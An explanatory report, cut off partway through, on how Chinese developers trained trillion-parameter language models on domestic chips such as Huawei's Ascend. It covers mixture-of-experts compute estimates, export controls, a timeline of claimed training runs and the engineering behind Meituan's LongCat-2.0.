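# Training trillion-parameter AI models in China without Western hardware

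## What does it take to train a trillion-parameter model, and what does "without Western hardware" mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually measure its size in parameters, the numerical values it learns from data, and the largest models now have more than a trillion. Training a model that large takes thousands of accelerators (chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI), and for years most developers, including those in China, bought theirs from the American company Nvidia. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) examined 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware.

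The United States has restricted sales of the best accelerators to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers now say they can train trillion-parameter models without them. The best-known case is LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the food-delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, ranked it as the country's largest model trained on local chips. The significance of such a claim depends on how much computation the model took and what the speaker means by "local".

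### From raw text to a working model

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model tries to predict each of trillions of tokens from the ones before it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful one through examples of good answers and practice on tasks that people or software can grade. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which doesn't change its parameters.

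Pre-training takes in most of the text. SK Telecom's A.X K2, a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, learned from about 8.5 trillion tokens, of which some 8.2 trillion went into pre-training, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). (The share of the computation can be lower than the share of tokens, since in post-training a model often has to write long practice answers before anyone can grade them.)

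Pre-training is also the most demanding stage for the hardware, because all the chips work on a single computation. At each step, the software divides a batch of text among the chips. Each chip runs its share forwards through the model to get predictions, then backwards to work out how much each parameter contributed to the errors. The chips combine their corrections, update the parameters and start the next step, so the fast chips have to wait for the slowest. One faulty chip can stall thousands of others and force the run to restart from its last saved copy. Inference is much more tolerant of slow or faulty chips, because an operator can run many separate copies of a model on small groups of chips, and a group that fails interrupts only the requests it was handling.

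*The Harder Half*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, describes pre-training as keeping a single computation running across tens of thousands of chips for weeks. It argues that export controls always depended on limiting this stage, since Chinese chips had been good enough for inference for some time. Post-training can be done with far fewer chips. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Huawei chips post-trained a model as large as LongCat-2.0, with all of its parameters trainable.

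A trillion-parameter model needs many chips just to fit in memory. At two bytes each, the parameters take up two terabytes. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them could barely hold the parameters. Training needs several times more memory to store the corrections to the parameters and the running averages that steady those corrections. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another throughout training.

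Training therefore depends on more than a chip's arithmetic speed. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. It also needs fast links to other accelerators. Manufacturers now sell supernodes, which join hundreds or thousands of accelerators so tightly that they work almost as one machine. Huawei calls its version SuperPoD. All this hardware also needs software. CANN, Huawei's low-level software for Ascend chips, dates from 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often found it unstable and poorly documented. Huawei also has its own framework for building and training models, MindSpore.

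### Why a trillion parameters is less than it sounds

LongCat-2.0 and most other recent models of its size are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large sub-network in most of its layers with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. The layer runs only those experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

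The idea is old. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces it to 1991, when all the experts still worked on every input and a bigger model therefore cost proportionately more to run. Only later did researchers have the router choose a handful, and from then on a model's total parameters and its computation per token could grow separately. Li gives a rough formula for the active parameters, the ones that work on any single token:

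P(active) ≈ P(always on) + (k / N) × P(routed)

Here P(routed) is the number of parameters in all the experts that the router can select, N is the number of those experts in a layer, and k is how many the router selects. P(always on) is the number of parameters that every token passes through, including those in any experts that the designers exempt from routing.

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters. For each token, its router picks 8 of 384 experts, or one in 48. If the 384 experts contain about 1.03 trillion parameters, each token uses about 21 billion of them, plus about 11 billion that are always active. That matches the 32.6 billion active parameters that Li lists, about 3% of the total. The proportion has stayed low as models have grown. Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to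 the reference list of *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a developer needed for training. Li recounts that Google's GShard, an early system of this type, passed 600 billion parameters on 2,048 chips. That was years before anyone in China tried to train a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips.

A mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but hardly any memory or communication. The cluster must still store all trillion parameters. In each mixture-of-experts layer, tokens must travel to the chips that hold their chosen experts, and the results must travel back. If the router sends too many tokens to certain experts, the chips that hold them fall behind and the other chips have to wait. A cluster with fast chips but slow links can therefore perform poorly on such a model.

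### Counting the computation

Engineers count training computation in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is now the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) contains the reasoning behind the 6. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The way back costs about twice as much, another 4N. The formula comes from work on dense models, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that even there researchers disagreed about which parameters to include in N. For a mixture-of-experts model the sensible choice is the active ones, as the idle experts do no arithmetic.

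Take an invented model with 1 trillion parameters in total, 30 billion of them active, and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who put in the full trillion by mistake would get 1.2 × 10²⁶, more than thirty times too much.

Converting this into chips and days also requires the model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful model computation. Blablová and Rahman put the Ascend 910C's peak at about 752 trillion operations a second. If a team gets an assumed 30% of that, the invented model needs about 185,000 chip-days, or about 18 days on 10,000 chips and half a year on 1,000. At 15% utilisation, both times double. A model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3, trained on the same text, would need about three and a half times as much computation. For comparison, DeepSeek's V3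 model took 2,788,000 hours of Nvidia chip time, or roughly 116,000 chip-days, which the Washington think tank CSIS discusses in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

The estimate is too low for two reasons. First, it leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones in a long text. The 2020 paper justified this omission as long as a model's width (how many numbers represent each token) exceeded a twelfth of the text length. For a text of a million tokens, the width would have to exceed 83,000, far more than in real models. Developers tend to use such long texts for only a small part of the run, which limits the error. The second and larger omission is everything outside the final run, namely the trial runs, failed attempts and post-training. CSIS quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who calls the final pre-training run a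 very unhelpful basis for estimating what a model cost. A lab that can finish one such run on Chinese chips may still lack the capacity for all the experiments needed to build a better model.

### What the export controls restrict

Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them. Often they could not, mainly because of export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad set on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It covers advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory.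 Huawei was already under narrower rules. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), the first Trump administration put the company on a list of firms whose suppliers need a licence, and in 2020 extended the requirement to any manufacturer that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. Nvidia therefore slowed the links on its A100 and H100 chips and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800, as CSIS describes, until Washington changed the thresholds in October 2023. In 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking tool, and the United States has also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on such tools with its own.

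Since 2025 Washington has loosened some rules and tightened others. In August 2025 it approved sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip better suited to inference, in return for 15% of the proceeds. Since January 2026 the Bureau has judged applications to export the stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, and the government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the arrangement and the doubts about its legality. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed a licence to supply chips to any data centre, even outside China, that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

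The Chinese government has also restricted imports of Nvidia chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. If a Chinese lab trains without Nvidia chips in late 2026, Chinese restrictions may be as much the reason as US ones.

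### Three readings of "without Western hardware"

In its weakest sense, "without Western hardware" means that a model was trained without accelerators from Nvidia or its American rival AMD. Even this claim usually rests on the developer's word. On its model page for *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan writes that the full training run took place on "AI ASIC superpods", which it calls "alternative hardware platforms". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of job, while a graphics processor is more general. The term "AI ASIC superpods" doesn't identify a manufacturer or a country, and taken literally it would also fit Google's AI chips. China AI Dispatch reports that Meituan described the cluster as "domestic" in other statements. Developers may have a reason to be vague. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend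 chips would violate US export controls.

A stronger reading is that Chinese companies designed the accelerators. This is what people in the industry normally mean by a domestic chip, regardless of who manufactured it. "Western hardware" is also a loose term, since TSMC makes Nvidia's own H200 in Taiwan. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC also made more than two million of the processor dies for an earlier Ascend chip. When China Telecom presented a 285-billion-parameter model in November 2026, Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* reported that the work used 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and no Nvidia processors. The accelerators were therefore Chinese by design, but this doesn't establish where their silicon or memory came from.

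In the strictest sense, "without Western hardware" means that the whole supply chain is Chinese, including the processors, their memory and the factory tools used to make both. Most announcements do not claim this. Labs buy finished accelerators and cannot easily verify where every part came from, and China AI Dispatch regards high-bandwidth memory as a dependency for which China has no domestic substitute yet. But the strict sense matters most for judging whether Washington could still cut off the supply. A successful training run on Chinese-designed chips with foreign memory shows that engineers can make those chips work together at scale. It does not show whether China could keep making them if it lost access to the foreign parts.

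The word "trained" also needs care, because the Shenzhen run began with a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. The run therefore does not show whether the same chips could have handled pre-training, which is the longer stage. In June, Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that a growing number of labs were experimenting with moving the earlier phases of training onto domestic chips.

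## Which trillion-parameter models have been trained on Chinese chips, and when?

In June 2026, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model of more than a trillion parameters that it says it pre-trained on Chinese chips. No other developer has publicly claimed to have pre-trained a model this large on Chinese chips and also let others download it. Huawei and China Telecom announced trillion-parameter models earlier, in 2023 and 2024, but neither released the weights, the learned parameters that outsiders would need to run and test the model. Some people also mention a run in October 2026, but general searches in English and Chinese turned up no announcement of one.

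### The October date

The date may come from rumours about Zhipu, a Beijing company whose models are called GLM. On 9 October the technology site ITBear reported, in *智谱AI新一代大模型路线曝光*, that GLM-5.4 and GLM-5.5 would both exceed a trillion parameters. Another rumour was that Zhipu would release a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that month. By 21 October the rumoured size had risen to between 2.5 and 3.5 trillion, according to *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, an investor's post on the finance portal 东方财富网. The new range came from notes, circulating online, of a conversation with a Zhipu expert. The news site 快科技 reported the notes in *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026), with a release date of late October or early November, and warned that it could not fully confirm them.

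No such model appeared in either month. GLM-5.4 has only a little over 700 billion parameters, according to 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026). In *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, the financial journalist 吕 (2026) reported on 23 November that Zhipu's management expected to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in December. None of these reports names the chips Zhipu is using to train GLM-5.5. The investor's post adds that several labs are considering five-trillion-parameter models on domestic chips, but this is also hearsay.

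iFlytek's Spark-X2.6, a 293-billion-parameter model released in October, did come with a claim of domestic hardware. Someone may have confused the two stories.

### Early claims, 2023 to 2025

Huawei researchers reported training a trillion-parameter model on the company's own chips as early as March 2023. Their paper describes training PanGu-Σ, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.085 trillion parameters, on 512 Ascend 910 chips over about 100 days. They started with parameters from PanGu-α, an older and much smaller Huawei model, and trained the enlarged model on 329 billion tokens. That is very little text for a model of this size. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on over a hundred times as many tokens, more than 35 trillion according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

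Huawei published its paper on the trillion-parameter model PanGu-Σ five months after the American controls began in October 2022. Chinese engineers could not yet give a model of that size enough training to make it competitive. Still, the paper complicates a popular account of Meituan's achievement, which the analyst Paul Triolo gives in Fortune (2026) when he says that nobody could have imagined such a run when the controls began.

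China Telecom, one of the three big state-owned phone companies, came next. In September 2024 it said that its AI institute had trained a trillion-parameter model, which it did not name, on a cluster of 10,000 domestic chips, and called this a first for China. The institute released a smaller related model, TeleChat2-115B, that anyone could download and test, but outsiders had only the company's word for the larger one. They could not tell whether the institute had trained it on trillions of tokens or only long enough to show that the software worked at that size. The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that China could train a useful trillion-parameter model in 2024.

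In 2025 Huawei published much fuller accounts of two models with fewer than a trillion parameters. In April it described Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, which its engineers trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. In May it described Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, which they trained using about 6,000 Ascend chips.

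The smaller of the two is the more surprising. Because it is dense, all 135 billion parameters count in the usual estimate of training computation:

C(Pangu Ultra) = 6 × (135 × 10⁹) × (13.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP

LongCat-2.0 has about 48 billion active parameters on average, a figure that appears in the post on 东方财富网. With 35 trillion tokens, the same formula gives

C(LongCat-2.0) = 6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP

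By early 2025, Huawei had already used about as much computation to train one model on Ascend chips as Meituan used a year later for LongCat-2.0, which has more than ten times as many parameters. LongCat-2.0 was harder to train mainly because Meituan had to spread a far larger model over many more chips and keep tokens moving between its experts. Progress has been much steadier in training computation than in parameter count, which jumped in June 2026.

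Huawei sells the chips, so it has an incentive to present them well. In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter Huawei model from that year, and argued that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied this and said it had developed and trained the model on Ascend chips. The accusation mattered because starting from Alibaba's weights would have let Huawei skip most of the pre-training.

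Other developers were making smaller claims by then. *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, from Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main site for sharing open models, lists several. Baidu documented how it trained its Qianfan-VL models, which handle images as well as text, on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips. At the start of 2026, Zhipu and China Telecom made similar announcements about GLM-Image, an image generator, and TeleChat3. Ant Group, the payments company, used domestic chips for its Ling models and reported saving about 20% on each trillion tokens of training. The Ling series includes a trillion-parameter model, Ling-1T, from October 2025. But the 20% saving matches a figure Ant published that March for a 290-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show which chips were used to train Ling-1T.

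### The two runs of June 2026

By 2026 trillion-parameter models were no longer unusual in China, but most developers did not claim to have trained them on domestic hardware. The Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter scientific model, on 4 February 2026. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) says the model uses 8 of its 512 experts for each problem, so about 22 billion parameters are active, but does not identify the training chips. DeepSeek's V4 models run on Ascend chips, among others, but press reports say DeepSeek trained them on Nvidia hardware, as the technology outlet 数智前线 notes in *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). So a Chinese lab's trillion-parameter model was not necessarily trained on Chinese chips, even if it runs on them.

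In early June 2026, a team from a Shenzhen college, the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, Huawei and other institutions announced the Shenzhen run. It used about a thousand Ascend 910C chips and started from V4-Pro, one of these DeepSeek models. According to 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), the run was post-training, including practice on 3,000 worked examples of mathematical modelling, although the article's headline calls it the training of a trillion-parameter model. The team completed just over 1,500 steps, at a final speed of 27 seconds each. At that speed the whole run would take about eleven hours.

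In a much larger run, Meituan spent more than a month pre-training LongCat-2.0 on over 50,000 domestic chips, and it released the weights on 30 June. The American consultancy Trivium China, in *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026), called LongCat-2.0 the largest model fully trained on Chinese-made chips.

Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 may also qualify. 数智前线 reports that Baidu trained it on a cluster of Kunlun chips, but gives no parameter count. Baidu said the previous version, ERNIE 5.0, had 2.4 trillion parameters. If ERNIE 5.1 also has more than a trillion, and if Baidu did all the pre-training on Kunlun chips and finished before June, then Baidu trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips before Meituan did. None of those conditions is certain, so ERNIE 5.1 is not in the table.

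| Date | Developer and model | Parameters (total / active) | Chips | Stage trained | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Huawei, PanGu-Σ | 1.085 trillion / – | 512 Ascend 910 | Pre-training, starting from an older model's parameters | Paper |
| September 2024 | China Telecom, unnamed | 1 trillion / – | 10,000 domestic chips, maker not named | "Trained", no details | Announcement |
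| April 2025 | Huawei, Pangu Ultra | 135 billion, all active | 8,192 Ascend | Pre-training and post-training | Paper |
| May 2025 | Huawei, Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion / 39 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | Pre-training and post-training | Paper, with weights later |
| June 2026 | Shenzhen team, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training only | Announcement and some results |
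| 30 June 2026 | Meituan, LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion / about 48 billion | Over 50,000 domestic chips, maker not named by Meituan | Pre-training and post-training | Weights and technical account |
| 22 October 2026 | iFlytek, Spark-X2.6 | 293 billion / 30 billion | "Fully domestic" | Stages not listed | Weights |
| November 2026 | China Telecom, Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion / 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training and post-training | Weights and 32-page report |

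*A dash means that no reliable figure is available.*

The list is biased towards successes, since those are the runs companies announce. The post on 东方财富网 repeats rumours of three recent failures at Chinese labs, each with a different cause, but says none of them is confirmed. Nobody outside the labs knows how many attempts to train a trillion-parameter model on domestic chips have failed.

### Why the autumn models were smaller

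The models that iFlytek and China Telecom released in the autumn each have less than a third of a trillion parameters. Zhang (2026) covered the launch of iFlytek's model, Spark-X2.6, in *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* for the state-run Global Times. iFlytek said that it had built the model entirely on domestic computing infrastructure, and its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, claimed an advance in training models for long tasks on domestic chips. Liu's claim sounds more like post-training than pre-training, but 数智前线 had reported in July that iFlytek trained all its Spark models on Ascend chips.

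iFlytek seems to have had hardware for something bigger. The same article describes its second Ascend cluster, planned at 30,000 chips and intended partly for mixture-of-experts models of around a trillion parameters. Much of it was in service by June. Yet in October iFlytek released a model with 293 billion. An observer at the launch told Zhang that the industry was putting less emphasis on sheer size and more on whether models were useful at work and could run on domestic chips.

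China Telecom gave a more specific reason. Its engineers set two limits for Xing4.1-Preview before they built it, according to the technology outlet 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The model had to have fewer than 300 billion parameters in total and fewer than 20 billion active. They wanted it for agents, programs that call a model again and again to work through a long task. A delay at each call adds up over hundreds of calls, so a smaller and quicker model can finish sooner. (The Global Times dates the release to early December, but 量子位 was already describing it on 29 November.)

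This argument is sensible and would apply equally to a company with unlimited Nvidia chips, but a company short of chips would also choose a smaller model and might prefer to talk about speed. China Telecom used about a sixth as many chips as Meituan. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai lab MiniMax, was more open about the shortage when he presented its M4 model in December. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that he gave the model 50 marks out of 100 and said the biggest constraint had been computing power. They also report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips and regards this as experience for larger runs later. This suggests that ByteDance had yet to train its largest models on domestic chips.

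### Which was first?

At least three of these projects have been described as a first. China Telecom said its model was the first with a trillion parameters to be trained on a fully domestic cluster of 10,000 chips. 数智前线 calls LongCat-2.0 the first trillion-parameter model to complete its training on domestic hardware. 快科技 claims that the Shenzhen run was the first time anyone other than DeepSeek had post-trained all of V4-Pro on a domestic cluster. Shen and Trivium China were more cautious about LongCat-2.0, calling it only the largest so far.

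No trillion-parameter model in the table meets all three of these requirements: the developer did the pre-training, outsiders can download the model, and the developer has named the chips. The Shenzhen team used a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. PanGu-Σ and China Telecom's unnamed model were pre-trained by their developers, but outsiders cannot download them. LongCat-2.0 meets the first two requirements, but Meituan has not said who made the chips. Xing4.1-Preview meets all three, but it has 285 billion parameters.

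Pre-training is the most important of these requirements because it is the hardest stage for a cluster. Public weights let anyone check a model's size and quality, so a developer can't pass off a half-trained model as finished for long. But the weights don't record which chips produced them. A developer could train a model on Nvidia hardware and describe it as domestic, and nobody could tell from the file. Naming the chips doesn't prove which ones were used either, but it gives suppliers, employees and rival engineers a specific claim to contradict.

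China Telecom has done the most to show its hardware at work. According to Chi and Xu, it livestreamed the control system of its training cluster for three days in late November, showing the real-time status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips. Viewers could see that the cluster existed and was busy, but they had to trust the company about what it was computing. Meituan has offered nothing comparable for LongCat-2.0.

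PanGu-Σ has the best claim to be the first trillion-parameter model trained on Chinese-designed chips. China Telecom was wrong to call its own model the first in 2024, unless the definition includes the size and wholly domestic make-up of the cluster. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the first to be trained on as much text as a modern model needs and then released for others to test. That achievement is more important, but the claim depends on Meituan's account of its own cluster. Meituan has not named the chips, but 数智前线 learned from its own sources that all 50,000 were Huawei's Ascend. It also points out that Meituan previewed the model at a Huawei Cloud conference on 5 June, more than three weeks before the release.

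## How was Meituan's LongCat-2.0 trained, and how good is it?

To train LongCat-2.0, Meituan had to write much of the software that Nvidia's customers get ready-made. In the company's own tests, the model wrote code about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then one of the leading American models, and clearly worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The published figures for the training run are plausible, but they suggest that the cluster used only a small part of its chips' computing capacity.

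Meituan has not published a full paper on LongCat-2.0. It has described the model in a launch post, on a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and in a statement on WeChat, and team members have talked to Chinese journalists. *LongCat 2.0: inside Meituan's 1.6T open-weight model*, by Rama Adi Nugraha (2026) of the software company eesel, compares the launch claims with the released files. Nugraha found that a user had asked Meituan for a paper on 5 July and was still waiting for a reply a month later.

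### The design

LongCat-2.0 was developed from LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter model that Meituan described in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). Both models contain "zero-computation experts", which return their input unchanged. When the router sends a token to some of these experts, fewer working experts process it, so the model can do less arithmetic for an easy token than for a hard one. LongCat-Flash uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token. LongCat-2.0 uses about 33 to 56 billion, according to *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* in the newsletter xyzlabs. The usual figure of 48 billion is an average.

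Both models also have a shortcut around the experts, which gives the chips other computation to do while tokens travel between them. For LongCat-Flash, the team split the tokens into two blocks, so that one could travel while the chips worked on the other. According to BestHub's *How LongCat‑Flash Achieves Record Speed and Efficiency for a 560B MoE Model*, this reduced the communication that didn't overlap with computation from 25.3% to 8.4%.

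LongCat-2.0 also has a 135-billion-parameter lookup table, an idea from a smaller model, LongCat-Flash-Lite. A language model normally starts by replacing each token with a stored list of numbers, called its embedding. LongCat-2.0 also stores embeddings for sequences of up to five tokens, so a common phrase can have its own entry. Storing the table takes memory, but looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic.

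Meituan added this table because extra experts had stopped helping. About 97% of the model's parameters are already idle for any given token, and xyzlabs reports that another 135 billion parameters' worth of experts brought negligible gains. According to *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), the browser company Tabbit's summary of Meituan's post, lookup tables lost their advantage in experiments when they held more than half of all parameters. They hold about 8% in LongCat-2.0.

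### Three years of preparation

Tech Buzz China (2026), in *The Month China Closed the AI Stack*, traces the project back to July 2023. Most engineers then thought Chinese accelerators were good enough for inference but not for training large language models. Meituan's team began adapting its training software anyway and met the chip vendor every week. In September it set up a group to test the software one operator at a time. (An operator is a routine that performs one step of a model's arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices.)

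When the team first started up a 10,000-card cluster, the scheduler, which assigns work to machines, failed before training began because the amount of memory the job needed was too large a number for it to store. The team finished its first complete training run around the Lunar New Year of 2024. A former member told journalists that this run had already shown domestic chips to be fully viable for training leading models, more than two years before Meituan said so publicly.

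Meituan may also have trained the earlier LongCat-Flash on Chinese chips, like those it probably used for LongCat-2.0, but it hasn't said which chips it used. Tech Buzz China notes that LongCat-Flash's 2025 report referred to "accelerators" where most developers would write "GPUs". BestHub gives the model's peak memory use as under 60 gigabytes per device, which would suit the Chinese chips.

LongCat-2.0's training must have been largely finished by late April 2026, when Meituan opened a preview to testers. According to Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek previewed its V4 model the same day. At about the same time, a free model called Owl Alpha, with no named developer, appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. The news site Forkast reports that Owl Alpha processed about 559 billion tokens a day at its peak. It disappeared on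 30 June, the day Meituan launched LongCat-2.0.

Users had already guessed that Owl Alpha and LongCat-2.0 were connected because their response times and context lengths matched. Meituan's launch post doesn't mention Owl Alpha. But in a statement quoted in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, the company said a preview of LongCat-2.0 had become one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, which fits Owl Alpha. This popularity is weak evidence of quality, since the model was free to use.

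### Getting the same answer twice

Much of the team's work went into making the cluster produce exactly the same result whenever it repeated a calculation. Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. An accelerator splits long sums among many cores and often adds their partial results in whatever order they finish, so two runs on the same data can give slightly different results.

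A single difference of this kind is harmless, but many together make real faults hard to spot. The worst faults in a large cluster are silent: a chip returns a wrong number and keeps running. One cause is a bit flip, a random change between a stored 0 and 1. If the average chip had one every ten years (an invented rate), a cluster of 50,000 chips would have about 14 a day. A flip in the last digit of a number hardly matters, but one in its exponent can make the number billions of times larger and damage the whole model at the next update.

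If every operator is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives exactly the same output, engineers can rerun a suspicious step, and any difference in the results must come from a fault. Meituan's *LongCat Flash Chat*, the model page for the earlier system, gives this as a reason for deterministic computation, along with exactly repeatable experiments. According to 数智前线, the team wrote deterministic operators for parts of the model including embeddings, attention and the expert layers. Developers on Nvidia hardware can usually take such operators from existing libraries.

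The hardest case was the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. Many later tokens contribute corrections to the same earlier token, and a deterministic version must add them in a fixed order, which makes the chip's cores wait for one another. The team's first deterministic version ran 20 to 70 times slower than the non-deterministic one. Machine Heart reports that a redesigned version lost only about 5% of the speed.

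The team also rewrote basic operators to reduce rounding errors. Tabbit mentions one technique, which is to add numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on until one total remains. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 additions in a row, and each can add a rounding error to the total. With pairwise addition, each number goes through only ten additions. Because the pairings are fixed, the result is also the same each time.

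One engineer told journalists that people expect domestic chips to make larger numerical errors but that the team had measured smaller ones. Meituan has not published those measurements, which may reflect the rewritten operators as well as the chips.

Meituan writes that pre-training involved "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction errors. If the model doesn't recover, engineers have to roll it back to an earlier saved copy and lose the work done since. Meituan's statement doesn't rule out spikes that went away by themselves or interruptions after which training resumed where it had stopped. Tabbit and xyzlabs both report that Meituan reduced its failure rate by more than 70%, which implies that some interruptions still happened. The software looked for faulty links, routed traffic around them and put them back into use only after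 a stress test.

### Working with less memory

In its launch post, Meituan says its accelerators have "significantly less per-device memory than an H800 (80 GB)", so the team had to split the model among more devices than it would have needed with Nvidia's chip. 数智前线 says the chips' memory was also slower to read.

The team saved memory by dividing the optimiser's running averages among devices instead of keeping a copy on each. The software also discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which takes extra time but frees memory. If a device was still about to run out, the software moved data to the host machine. The zero-computation experts also helped, because the router could send them the blank tokens that engineers use to pad short texts to a standard length.

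Meituan also grouped its machines into supernodes of up to 48 to speed up traffic between devices. According to Tabbit, this made pre-training about 30% faster.

### Reading a million tokens

Meituan wanted a model that could work through a large software project in one go, so it trained LongCat-2.0 on hundreds of billions of tokens of text in sequences of up to a million tokens. Ordinary attention takes a lot of computation at that length because it compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer, which is 500 billion for a million tokens.

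DeepSeek had already developed sparse attention, which requires less computation. A small component called the Lightning Indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, and the model applies full attention only to the tokens with the highest scores. Meituan started from this design and, according to Nugraha, identified two weaknesses. The選ected tokens are scattered in memory, so the chip has to make many small reads, and slow memory makes this worse. The indexer also still scores every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text length.

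Meituan's version, LongCat Sparse Attention, makes three changes:

- It picks part of its selection in contiguous stretches, which the chip can read in one sweep.
- It uses one selection for two neighbouring layers, since adjacent layers tend to pick out much the same tokens. This halves the indexer's work. (Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out in the same month, shares a selection across four layers, according to Tech Buzz China.)
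- For very long texts it can score whole blocks first and then only the tokens inside the best blocks. With blocks of 1,000 tokens (an invented size), a million-token text has 1,000 blocks. If the model keeps the best 50, it calculates about 51,000 scores for each new token, where DeepSeek's indexer would calculate a million.

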